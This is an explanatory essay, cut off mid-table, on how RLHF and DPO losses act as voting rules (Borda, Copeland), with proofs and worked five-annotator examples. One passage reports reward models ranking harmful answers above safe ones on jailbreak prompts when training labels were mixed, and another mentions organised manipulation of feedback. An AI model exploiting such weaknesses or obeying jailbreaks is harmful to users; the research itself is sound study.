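# The voting rules hidden inside preference loss functions

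## How can a training loss be a voting rule?

A language model first learns to predict text. It then continues a prompt in whatever way its training text makes likely, which is often not what anyone would want from an assistant. Developers therefore train it further, and much of this second stage relies on human judgement. Annotators read two or more responses to the same prompt and say which is better, and the developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. Annotators often disagree. If three of them prefer one response and two prefer another, the loss, which is the formula that training minimises, determines which response the model leans towards and by how much.

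Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups turn conflicting preferences into collective decisions. Its term for a procedure of this kind is a voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of voting and auction mechanisms learned from data, describes loss functions as implicit rules for combining preferences, which developers often adopt without asking whether they are fair or sensible.

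### From judgements to rewards

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) documents an early case, OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the system to imitate. For each of about 33,000 prompts, they then ranked four to nine responses from best to worst. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, a second neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error, to tune the language model to produce responses with high rewards. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

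Nobody asks the annotators for the reward itself. Developers infer it from the comparisons, and for that they need an assumption about how rewards relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952 (Ernst Zermelo had proposed it in 1929). Write r(x) for the reward of response x. The model puts the probability that an annotator prefers x to y at

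P(x beats y) = e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y)) = σ(r(x) − r(y)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. For each label in which an annotator preferred x to y, the Bradley–Terry loss is

−log σ(r(x) − r(y)).

If the reward model scores x higher by 2, the loss on this label is 0.13. If the rewards are equal, the loss is 0.69, and if x scores lower by 2, it is 2.13. Training adjusts the rewards to reduce the sum of these losses over all the labels. The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change it.

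Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, reaches the language model without the detour through a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the reinforcement learning step, in which developers maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model as it stood before preference training. A setting β fixes the size of the penalty. The best possible solution has a simple form: the trained model's probability π(x) is proportional to the reference probability π_ref(x) times e^(r(x)/β). Turning this round gives the reward as β·log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. Since the Bradley–Terry loss contains only gaps, the constant cancels, and the loss for a label that puts x over y becomes

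−log σ(β·log[π(x)/π_ref(x)] − β·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]).

The DPO loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with the logarithm of the model's change in probability as the reward. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) confirms that the two objectives are identical after a change of variables. DPO therefore produces the same ranking of responses as the Bradley–Terry loss, but the ranking reflects how much each response's probability increases relative to the reference model, not its final probability.

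### Ballots in, ranking out

Take a single prompt and a fixed set of responses to it, and let c(x,y) be the number of annotators who prefer x to y. Labels that agree with one another contribute identical terms to the total loss, so the sum over labels collapses into a sum over ordered pairs:

Loss = −Σ c(x,y) · log σ(r(x) − r(y)).

The annotators' opinions affect this expression only through the counts. Minimising it assigns a reward to every response, and sorting the responses by reward gives a ranking. This procedure turns a profile of individual ballots into a collective ranking, so it meets the definition of a voting rule.

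In the simplest case, annotators compare two responses, x and y. Suppose three prefer x and two prefer y, and let d be the reward gap r(x) − r(y). The loss is −3·log σ(d) − 2·log σ(−d). Its slope, −3(1 − σ(d)) + 2σ(d), is zero when σ(d) = 3/5, so the loss is lowest at d = log(3/2), or about 0.41. With two responses, minimising the loss therefore works as majority rule, because the response most annotators prefer gets the higher reward. The size of the gap also encodes the majority's 60 per cent share of the vote.

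The effect of that margin on the trained model depends on β. Suppose y is six times as likely as x under the reference model. With β = 1, the margin multiplies the odds of x over y by 1.5, so y is still likelier, by 4 to 1. With β = 0.1, the same margin multiplies those odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, so x becomes likelier, by nearly 10 to 1. For this reason, the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) warns that aggregation errors that look minor in the rewards can grow large in the finished model.

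With three or more responses, the pairs are no longer separate elections. Each response has a single reward that is used in every comparison, so a lopsided vote on one pair affects the others. The resulting ranking is no longer obvious from the formula, but it follows the Borda score, the number of pairwise votes a response wins.

The argument does not depend on the logistic function. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, write the general form of the loss as Σ c(x,y)·ℓ(r(y) − r(x)), where ℓ is any function that penalises putting the less preferred response ahead. Setting ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^t) gives Bradley–Terry. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) uses the same definition, in which each choice of ℓ defines a voting rule whose output is the reward function with the lowest total loss.

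Design choices in preference training change the voting rule by changing either the weights c(x,y) in this expression or the function applied to the reward gaps. Counting each annotator once, however many labels they gave, rescales only some of the weights. Merging the labels on each pair by majority vote before training turns weights of 3 and 2 into 1 and 0, which leads to the Copeland score (the number of rivals a response beats). Replacing the logarithm with a squared error changes the function. Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the lowest point of the loss where it is, but a factor that differs from pair to pair can change the winner.

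The loss does not always have a minimum, which leaves a technical gap in this account. If all five annotators prefer x to y and there are no other responses, the loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows. Ge and colleagues therefore accept any ranking that comes arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that a finite minimum exists whenever any response can be linked to any other by a chain in which at least one annotator prefers each response to the next. This condition is easy to meet when several people judge every pair. Holliday and colleagues found that it held for 1,320 of the 1,399 profiles in CoVal, an OpenAI dataset of real preferences.

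### Five annotators and three responses

A small profile can show most of the differences between voting rules. Suppose three annotators rank response A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. The counts are as follows.

| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 | 2 |
| A against C | 3 | 2 |
| B against C | 5 | 0 |

A beats each rival 3 to 2, so it is the Condorcet winner. Yet two of the five annotators rank A last, while B is first or second on every ballot and beats C unanimously. The loss still has a minimum despite that unanimous result, because some annotators prefer C to A, some prefer A to B, and all prefer B to C.

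In the eighteenth century, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet argued over whether A or B should win in profiles like this one. Condorcet counted the contests a candidate wins, while Borda counted the votes a candidate receives across those contests. The debate remains unsettled, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*. Modern theorists mostly approach such disputes by defining properties, or axioms, that a rule might have and proving which rules have them. The eight axioms in the table below recur in work on preference training. Their definitions largely follow the encyclopedia, except for pairwise majority consistency, which comes from Ge and colleagues. The examples use the five ballots above.

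| Property | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Exchanging two annotators' opinions leaves the result unchanged. | An annotator with the ballot A, B, C trades it for a colleague's B, C, A; the collective ranking stays the same. |
| Neutrality | Exchanging two responses on every ballot exchanges them in the result. | If A and B trade places on all five ballots, they trade places in the collective ranking. |
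| Unanimity | If every annotator prefers x to y, x ranks above y. | B must rank above C. |
| Condorcet consistency | A Condorcet winner, where there is one, comes first. | A must come first. |
| Pairwise majority consistency | If some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, that ranking is the result. | The result must be A, B, C. |
| Reinforcement | If two separate groups choose the same winner, so does the merged group. | If a second team of annotators also produces A as winner, pooling the two teams must not unseat it. |
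| Monotonicity | Raising a response on some ballots, with the others in the same order, never lowers it in the result. | If the two annotators with B, C, A change to B, A, C, A must not fall. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The collective order of x and y depends only on how each annotator orders x and y. | After that same change, A and B must keep their order, since nobody has changed their mind about that pair. |

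The loss satisfies anonymity because the counts c(x,y) do not record who held which opinion. It satisfies neutrality as long as each response can take any reward, because the sum then treats every response alike. With two responses, the standard loss is majority rule, as the calculation above showed. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule in this case that satisfies anonymity, neutrality, unanimity and a strong form of monotonicity in which any extra support breaks a tie.

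But with three responses, majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose one annotator ranks A over B over C, a second ranks B over C over A, and a third ranks C over A over B. The group then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by 2 to 1. Rewards can't form such a cycle because they are numbers. For these rankings, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when all three rewards are equal, so a reward model that minimizes it would rate the responses as tied, even though a majority has a preference on every pair.

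Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more candidates, no rule can turn every possible set of voters' rankings into a collective ranking while satisfying unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, unless one voter is a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail.

A training loss always outputs a ranking, because rewards are numbers, and anonymity rules out a dictator. A loss that handles every profile must therefore violate either unanimity or independence on some of them. This is not in itself a defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) points out that Arrow regarded his conditions as value judgements, and there are situations in which nobody should want all of them.

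### Voters or witnesses?

Many machine learning researchers would object to comparing a training loss to a voting rule. The Bradley–Terry model began as a statistical description of noisy measurement, in which each response has one true quality, annotators perceive it with error, and fitting the rewards recovers it as well as the data allow. On this view, a 3 to 2 split means that two responses are nearly equally good. Ge and colleagues reply that people can disagree because their values differ, in which case there is no common truth behind the labels and the split means that two groups want different things.

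The counts look the same whether annotators have different preferences or make mistakes. In the five-annotator profile, the ballots fall into two groups, with identical rankings within each group. Independent mistakes would rarely produce this pattern, but five people are too few to prove anything.

The philosopher Steve Coyne divides annotators' roles more carefully in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers don't have time to consider. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority, as a representative sample of the public whose decision is itself a reason to build the system one way. Which role fits depends on the question. Coyne recommends the first for a chatbot's tone, since there is no fact of the matter and the product belongs to the designers. Judging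 whether a medication dose is correct requires evidence about facts, and judging whether it is offensive to reproduce a word from a popular song requires evidence about community standards. Coyne thinks annotators should have the authority to decide whether a model takes a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuses to answer.

Only the last of these roles is voting in the full sense. It requires the annotators to be a random or representative selection and the designers to agree to respect their decisions, conditions that famous datasets do not meet. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, who wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". Coyne classes that project as extension, and Anthropic's early work, which let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, as evidence.

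The objection is right about what many annotators are there to do, but the loss still contains a voting rule, because it combines their labels by the same arithmetic whatever their role, and that arithmetic decides whether A or B comes first. The annotators' role does affect which properties of the rule deserve concern and how it should treat disagreement. Unanimity is hard to give up under any reading. Independence of irrelevant alternatives is harder to justify for witnesses than for voters. If annotators are reporting on quality, how B fares against A is evidence of how good B is, and a rule that ignored it when comparing B with C would lose information. When annotators extend the designers' views or testify to a fact, Coyne thinks it is usually acceptable to reduce a split to a single yes or no, since the minority labels are mostly noise. But when they report a community's standards,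 the model should learn the size of the split, which a single yes or no discards.

### Where the analogy strains

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes how preference training differs greatly from a typical election. An election has a short list of candidates, but the possible responses to a prompt are unlimited, and annotators see only a sample of them. Each annotator compares a few pairs, with no guarantee about who judges which pair, and the annotators may not represent the people who will use the model. The goal is also different, because developers want a score for any response to any prompt, including those that no annotator has seen.

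Some properties are less important under these conditions. A ban on ties for first place matters little when nobody is choosing a single winner, and Dai and Fleisig consider strategic voting a less pressing worry with so many candidates. Other properties need to be restated. Dai and Fleisig's version of unanimity covers responses and annotators absent from the training data, and it allows for a margin, so very slight preferences impose no requirement.

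Sparse data pose a more basic problem for the voting interpretation. If a dataset has only one label per pair, c(x,y) is 1 in one direction and 0 in the other, so there is no vote to count on that prompt. Disagreement then appears only across prompts, when different people label similar questions differently, and the reward model combines their labels because one network scores the responses to every prompt. In such cases, the counts in the pairwise objective are best understood as the shares of a large sample of annotators who would have preferred each response. Halpern and colleagues make this explicit by replacing the counts with probabilities for a whole population.

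Because responses share one network, a label ranking x above y can also raise or lower the model's score for a third response z that resembles one of them. Holliday and colleagues leave out these connections and let each response's probability move freely, so that any pathology that still appears must come from the aggregation. But a rule that behaves well with free rewards can fail once the network ties rewards together. Ge and colleagues prove that unanimity can fail in this way when rewards are a linear function of a response's features. Halpern and colleagues also caution that good aggregation in the reward model does not guarantee good aggregation in the language model trained against it, which is the model users interact with.

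## Which voting rule does the standard loss follow?

The Bradley–Terry loss follows the Borda rule, because the rewards that minimize it rank responses by Borda score. In its usual form, the Borda rule gives points by position. With three candidates, a first place earns two points, a second place one, and a third place none. These points equal the number of rivals the candidate beats on that ballot, so counting pairwise votes gives the same score. In the five-annotator profile, B scores 7 from two first places and three second places, A scores 6 from three first places, and C scores 2 from two second places.

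*An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* shows that adding up majority margins gives the same order. A wins two contests by one vote each, for a total of +2. B loses to A by one vote but wins its other contest by five, for a total of +4, so it finishes ahead of A.

### The proof

Fix one prompt, and suppose that n annotators each judge every pair of responses. The loss is −Σ c(x,y)·log σ(r(x) − r(y)). To find its minimum, vary the reward of one response x and hold the others still. For each rival y, two terms of the loss contain r(x). The votes for x over y contribute a slope of −c(x,y)·(1 − σ(r(x) − r(y))), and the votes for y over x contribute c(y,x)·σ(r(x) − r(y)). Since c(x,y) + c(y,x) = n, these add up to

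n·σ(r(x) − r(y)) − c(x,y).

At the minimum, the sum of these slopes over all rivals is zero, so

Σ c(x,y) = Σ n·σ(r(x) − r(y)), with both sums over every y other than x.

The left side is the number of votes x won, which is its Borda score. The right side is the number of votes the fitted rewards predict for x. At the minimum, each response's observed wins equal its predicted wins. The loss is convex, so any point that satisfies these equations is a minimum.

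It remains to show that a higher score means a higher reward. The sums for two responses cover slightly different rivals, because no response faces itself. To fix this, give each response an imaginary contest against itself in which it wins half the votes, as σ(0) = 1/2 would predict. The equation becomes

Borda(x) + n/2 = n·F(r(x)), where F(t) = Σ σ(t − r(z)), summed over all responses z.

F is the same function for every response, and it increases with t because the logistic function does. So x has a higher Borda score than y exactly when it has a higher reward.

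Most of this argument is old. Zermelo published the equation that sets observed wins equal to predicted wins in 1929, while working on chess tournaments, and Bradley, Terry and Ford rediscovered it in the 1950s. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) studies his method of solving it by repeated substitution, which reaches the solution from any starting point if a finite solution exists. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, report an informal argument for the equation, which is that results alone can hardly show that a team should have expected to win more games than it did.

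According to Halpern and colleagues, the early authors assumed that the votes come from a Bradley–Terry model. The proof above doesn't need that assumption, which annotators with conflicting values will usually violate. Halpern and colleagues credit *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) with the version closest to their own. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) then brought the result to RLHF.

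### What the proof needs

The proof treats each prompt separately and assumes each response can be given any reward. A real model computes all its rewards with one network, so they can rank responses differently from the Borda order.

The proof also requires the same number of judgements on every pair. If the numbers differ, observed wins still equal predicted wins, but F is no longer the same function for every response, so the last step fails. Halpern and colleagues instead assume that each comparison is between two responses drawn independently from the same pool. The ranking then follows each response's chance of beating a randomly drawn response, so rivals that are drawn often count for more.

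Finally, the loss must have a finite minimum, which it lacks if, for example, one response loses every vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues handle such cases by adding a penalty of (λ/2)·r(x)² for each response, which guarantees a single finite minimum. The theorem still holds because the penalty only adds a multiple of t to F, so F still increases. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) instead perturbs the win counts until a minimum exists.

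### The Condorcet winner loses

For the five-annotator profile, setting C's reward to 0 and solving the equations gives rewards of about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. The fitted votes are as follows.

| Pair | Votes observed | Votes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 to 2 | 2.1 to 2.9 |
| A against C | 3 to 2 | 3.9 to 1.1 |
| B against C | 5 to 0 | 4.1 to 0.9 |

The rewards reproduce each response's total (6, 7 and 2) but get every individual contest wrong. For example, they imply that 58 per cent of annotators prefer B to A, when 60 per cent prefer A to B.

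The errors form a cycle. A gets 0.9 more votes against B than predicted, B gets 0.9 more against C, and C gets 0.9 more against A. These errors cancel out in each response's total, so they don't affect the rewards. Hamilton and colleagues describe the general case, in which reversing one result in each contest around a cycle leaves every total, and therefore the Bradley–Terry fit, unchanged. Doing this once to the five-annotator profile gives the counts for a different group, in which two annotators rank A over B over C, two rank B over A over C, and one ranks C over B over A. B is the Condorcet winner in that group. Both groups produce the same rewards, so nobody could tell from the rewards which response a majority preferred.

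### What Borda keeps and breaks

Under the conditions above, any property of the Borda rule also holds for the Bradley–Terry loss. The examples in this table use the five-annotator profile.

| Property | Satisfied? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Yes | If everyone ranks x above y, then on each ballot x beats y and every rival that y beats. |
| Monotonicity | Yes | Moving x up a ballot gives it more votes and never gives a rival more. |
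| Reinforcement | Yes | A merged group's scores are the sums of the separate groups' scores, so a response that leads in both still leads. |
| Condorcet consistency | No | A beats both rivals but comes second. |
| Majority criterion (a response that more than half the annotators rank first must win) | No | Three of the five annotators rank A first. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | No | A change in C's position can reverse the order of A and B. |

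A response can lose even when a large majority ranks it first, which violates the majority criterion. In the worst case, the remaining annotators all rank the majority's favourite last and the majority's second choice first. With m responses, the favourite then wins only if more than (m − 1)/m of the annotators rank it first. That threshold is two-thirds for three responses and eight-ninths for nine, the most that InstructGPT's contractors ranked at once. However, a response that loses every head-to-head contest can never come first, because it gets fewer than half the votes in each and so scores below average.

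Independence fails when the two annotators with the ballot B, C, A change it to B, A, C, as in the earlier illustration of the axiom. A's score rises to 8 while B's stays at 7, so A takes the lead. C now wins no comparisons, so its reward falls without limit, and the gap between A and B converges to log(3/2) in A's favour, as it would if annotators had compared only those two.

The mathematician Peyton Young proved in 1975 that any voting rule with reinforcement, anonymity and neutrality must award fixed points for each position on a ballot. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda is the only such rule that depends on pairwise vote shares alone. Apart from trivial cases, a developer who collects only pairwise labels and insists on all three properties must therefore use Borda.

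### Is broad acceptability a good thing?

B wins because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favoring broad acceptability over deep support. A response scores well if annotators find it tolerable against many rivals, and badly if it divides them.

Maskin (2024) offers a defence in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, using an example with the same two kinds of ballot as the five-annotator profile, held by 55 and 45 per cent of voters. He argues that a voter's ranking is evidence of how strongly they feel. An annotator who puts C between B and A probably sees a larger difference between B and A than one who ranks them next to each other. Maskin proves this for an observer with no advance reason to treat the three candidates differently. For instance, if an annotator's three utilities were drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the expected gap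 would be 1/4 between neighbours in the ranking and 1/2 between first and last. So the two annotators who rank A last probably prefer B to A more strongly than the other three prefer A to B.

On this view, the rule can respond to strength of feeling because it violates independence. Maskin weakens the axiom so that the order of x and y may also depend on how many candidates each voter places between them. He proves that Borda is the only rule that satisfies this weaker version along with continuity and several mild conditions, including anonymity, neutrality and a weak form of reinforcement. His proof assumes a continuum of voters, but *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends it to finite groups, such as groups of annotators.

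Supporters of majority rule are unconvinced. *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* responds to the mathematician Donald Saari, whom it credits with the most systematic defence of Borda so far. Maskin's argument also faces a practical difficulty in language models, because the responses in a comparison set are not interchangeable. A model generated them, and some may be near-copies of others, in which case a response's position between two rivals is weak evidence of how strongly anyone feels. Halpern and colleagues report a further criticism, that Borda rewards blandness. A distinctive answer that many people love and many dislike can lose to one that everybody finds adequate.

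### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues apply the Borda theorem to more than disagreement between people. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the criterion the annotator used, or a passing error of judgement. In each case the loss combines the conflicting labels by Borda score.

The first test used artificial data, where each response was a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, a response's utility equalled its number. From 0.8 upwards, it was either double the number or zero, with equal probability. Average utility therefore rose with the number across the whole range. But a response above 0.8 won only about half its comparisons, while one just below 0.8 won about 90 per cent. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda score and diverged from average utility.

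Their second test used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Because the criterion could often be guessed from the prompt, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then tested reward models trained on these labels on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 4 per cent of these prompts, compared with 52 per cent for the model trained only on helpfulness labels and 25 per cent for the model trained on both. Mixing the criteria therefore made the model prefer harmful answers more often than training on harmlessness alone. Many other ways of averaging the two sets of labels could also have produced an intermediate figure, so the artificial data are better evidence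 for Borda in particular.

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to output a range of possible scores for each response. Judging responses by the low end of that range penalises those on which the labels conflict. Their best version cut the figure for the mixture to 13 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent.

### Borda score against average utility

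A natural alternative is to choose the response with the highest average utility across annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda instead replaces each annotator's utility for a response with that response's percentile among all the responses, then averages the percentiles. Extreme utilities therefore count for less, which limits the influence of people with extreme views but also of people with a great deal at stake.

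They illustrate the drawback with a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This saves the majority a slight inconvenience, but some poorer students may miss information they need to afford college.

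In that example, Borda agrees with the majority but not with average utility. In a second example, the majority and average utility agree, but Borda differs from both.

| Response | Utility | Average utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 for 60% of annotators, 0 for the other 40% | 6 | 0.57 |
| Y | 3 for 90%, 1 for the other 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Z | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

The Borda score here is the average share of votes a response wins, counting a contest with itself as one half. The 10 per cent who give Y a utility of 1 are among those who give X zero. A majority prefers X to each rival, and X has more than twice the average utility of Y, yet the loss ranks Y first. Ballot positions misrepresent the strength of preferences here. Sixty per cent of annotators rank X and Y next to each other, though they give them utilities that differ by 7. Another 30 per cent put Z between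 Y and X, which suggests a larger gap, but their utilities for Y and X differ by only 3. Maskin's inference holds on average but can fail in any given case.

The two goals agree under some conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda ranks responses by average utility if individual departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution. Random errors of judgement may meet these conditions, but a split between rich and poor students does not, because it affects some responses far more than others.

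No other rule based on comparisons can always find the response with the highest average utility either. Suppose everyone gives response V a utility of 0. In one population, half the annotators give W a utility of 3 and half give it −1. In another, half give it 1 and half give it −3. Both populations split evenly when they vote, but W is better than V on average in the first and worse in the second. Numerical ratings would distinguish the two cases if they were honest.

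### Incentives to misreport

Annotators can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their rankings. In the five-annotator profile, B beats A by 7 to 6. If two of the three annotators who prefer A falsely rank B last, B's score falls to 5, C's rises to 4, and A wins with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues cite the philosopher Michael Dummett on this weakness of Borda and warn that it leaves RLHF open to manipulation.

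Other voting rules share Borda's problem. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when at least three candidates can win, any non-dictatorial rule that picks a single winner without using chance is open to misreporting. Maskin points out that rules based on ratings are more exposed, because voters gain from exaggerating even when there are only two candidates. Successful manipulation requires some idea of how others will vote, which a contractor working through isolated pairs is unlikely to have. An organised group that submits feedback on a public chatbot might find it easier.

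### How much utility can be lost?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far a voting rule can fall short of the best average utility. A rule's distortion is the highest average utility available divided by the average utility of the rule's choice, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 5 means that annotators may get, on average, only a fifth of the utility they could have had.

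Their model assumes that every annotator's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that annotators choose with some randomness, choosing x over y with probability σ(η·(u(x) − u(y))), where u is the annotator's own utility and η measures how reliably they choose what they like better. It also assumes that each comparison involves two independent draws from a fixed distribution of responses and that the number of comparisons is unlimited. Annotators who barely care choose almost at random, and their choices become more consistent as their preferences get stronger, so the vote shares contain some information about intensity. Without this randomness, Borda's distortion is infinite.

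The bounds depend on k = (η/2)·(1 + e^−η)/(1 − e^−η), which is close to η/2 when η is large. Gölz and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a distortion below k if each annotator makes one comparison and there are many responses. In their proof, a small minority has a utility of 1 for one response and 0 for the rest, and the majority has a tiny utility for every response except that one. With the right group sizes, every contest is an even split. The minority's favourite has k times the average utility of any other response, but no rule can identify it from the votes.

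Borda's distortion is always above k and at most k². At η = 10, these limits are about 5 and 25. For large η, Gölz and colleagues raise the lower limit to about η, twice the distortion of the best rule, maximal lotteries. This rule picks a response at random from a mixture chosen so that no other mixture beats it on average. These figures describe worst cases and don't predict how much utility a typical set of annotators would lose.

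All these figures leave out the reference model. When training must keep the language model close to it, the distortion of both RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with η. The example that shows this has three responses, and almost every comparison involves one that the reference model rarely produces. The rewards are therefore fitted mostly to those comparisons, so they can rank the other two responses in the wrong order. Because the trained model must stay close to the reference model, it has to divide nearly all its probability between those two. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can become if the compared responses are drawn from the reference model itself.

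## What changes if labels are merged by majority vote first?

When several annotators compare the same pair of responses, developers can train on every label or merge the labels into one by majority vote. Merging makes the Bradley–Terry loss rank responses by Copeland score, the number of rivals each one beats, instead of by Borda score. In the five-annotator profile, merging turns both of A's 3 to 2 wins and B's 5 to 0 win over C into 1 to 0 wins.

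| Response | Votes won (all labels kept) | Contests won (labels merged) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0 |

The winner changes from B to A, although no annotator has changed their mind.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove this with a lemma that covers both treatments. Let w(x,y) be the weight that the loss gives to putting x over y. If w(x,y) + w(y,x) is the same for every pair, minimizing the loss ranks each response x by its total weight, Σ w(x,y), summed over y. When developers keep all the labels, w(x,y) is the number of annotators who prefer x to y, and the total is the Borda score. After merging, w(x,y) is 1 if the majority prefers x and 0 otherwise, so the total is the number of responses x beats, as if the majority were the only voter in a Borda count. The merged case requires a majority on every pair, which an odd number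 of annotators guarantees if nobody declares a tie.

### Rewards without a limit

The lemma sets the slope of the loss to zero, which assumes that the loss has a finite minimum. Merging often removes that minimum. A Condorcet winner never loses a merged label, so raising its reward always lowers the loss. In the five-annotator profile, the merged labels put A over B, A over C and B over C, and the loss falls towards zero as the gaps between the rewards grow. At a finite minimum, A's predicted probabilities of beating B and C would have to add up to 2, but each is below 1.

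The penalty of (λ/2)·r(x)² that guarantees a finite minimum for Borda does the same here. At that minimum,

wins(x) + 1/2 = F(r(x)) + λ·r(x).

F increases with r(x), as in the Borda proof, so a response with more wins has a higher reward. With λ = 0.1, the rewards for A, B and C are 1.76, 0 and −1.76. With λ = 0.01, they are 3.39, 0 and −3.39. The penalty changes the size of the gaps but not the order, which the annotators determine. Stopping training early also keeps the rewards finite, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the ranking at that point follows the number of wins.

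In DPO, if the merged labels put A over B and nothing limits the reward gap, training keeps raising the odds of A over B, regardless of β or how rarely the reference model produced A. If developers kept the five separate labels on that pair alone, the reward gap would stop growing at log(3/2).

### What merging gains and loses

Merging the labels makes the loss Condorcet consistent, because a response that beats every rival has more wins than any other. Xiao and colleagues prove that it also satisfies pairwise majority consistency and the majority criterion. The loss also still satisfies unanimity, because if everyone ranks x above y, then x beats y and every response that y beats.

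Merging labels by majority vote discards the size of the majority. A vote of 51 to 49 and a vote of 100 to 0 both become 1 to 0, so the trained model can't learn from the merged labels which question divides people. This matters most when the minority labels reflect different values rather than mistakes.

Merging also breaks reinforcement. Suppose six more annotators join the original five. Two rank A over C over B, two rank C over B over A, and two rank B over A over C. On their own, these six produce a three-way tie, since each response wins one contest and loses one. The original five choose A. In the combined group, B beats A by 6 to 5 and C by 7 to 4, so B wins. Under Borda, the newcomers add six votes to every response, so the order doesn't change.

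Independence of irrelevant alternatives still fails, as Arrow's theorem requires, but less often than under Borda. When majority preferences contain no cycle, the Copeland order of two responses follows the majority vote between them. Changing a third response's position can therefore reverse that order only if a cycle exists before or after the change.

### One label per pair

Xiao and colleagues argue that ordinary preference training already behaves as if labels were merged by majority vote. Developers usually pay for only one label per pair, since a second would double the cost. Each count is therefore already 1 or 0, and merging changes nothing. They suggest this is why RLHF works well in practice despite failing so many axioms in theory. They call the equivalence "largely incidental" and recommend merging if developers start to collect several labels per pair.

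The theorem is correct, but it concerns the majority among the labels collected, and here each pair has only one label. Suppose the five-annotator profile describes a whole population, in which 60 per cent rank A over B over C and 40 per cent rank B over C over A, and a different randomly chosen person judges each pair. A wins both its contests 36 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6). B always beats C, so it wins both its contests whenever it beats A, which happens 40 per cent of the time. In the remaining 24 per cent of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three responses tie. A, the population's Condorcet winner, therefore comes first less often than B. If one person judged all three pairs, A would come first 60 per cent of the time, but only because the result would be that person's ranking.

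Averaging over many such prompts brings back the Borda rule. With one label per pair, A wins an average of 1.2 contests, B 1.4 and C 0.4, which are their Borda scores of 6, 7 and 2 divided by five. To the extent that a reward model treats similar responses to similar prompts alike, it fits these averages and ranks B first. One label per pair therefore gives the Copeland ranking of the labels on a single prompt but tends towards the population's Borda ranking across prompts, which weakens the proposed explanation for RLHF's success.

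### Small panels fall between the two rules

If a share p of the population prefers x to y, the probability that most of a random panel of m people agree, for odd m, is

Σ C(m,k)·p^k·(1 − p)^(m−k), summed over every k above m/2,

where C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from m. With 60 per cent support and a panel of three, this gives 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648. More than a third of such panels therefore side with the minority.

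The table shows the results of this formula for the same population, with a new panel for each prompt and one merged label per pair. The average weights on each pair still add up to 1, so the lemma applies to them.

| Panel size | Chance of siding with the 60% | A's average wins | B's average wins | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 1.20 | 1.40 | B |
| 3 | 0.648 | 1.30 | 1.35 | B |
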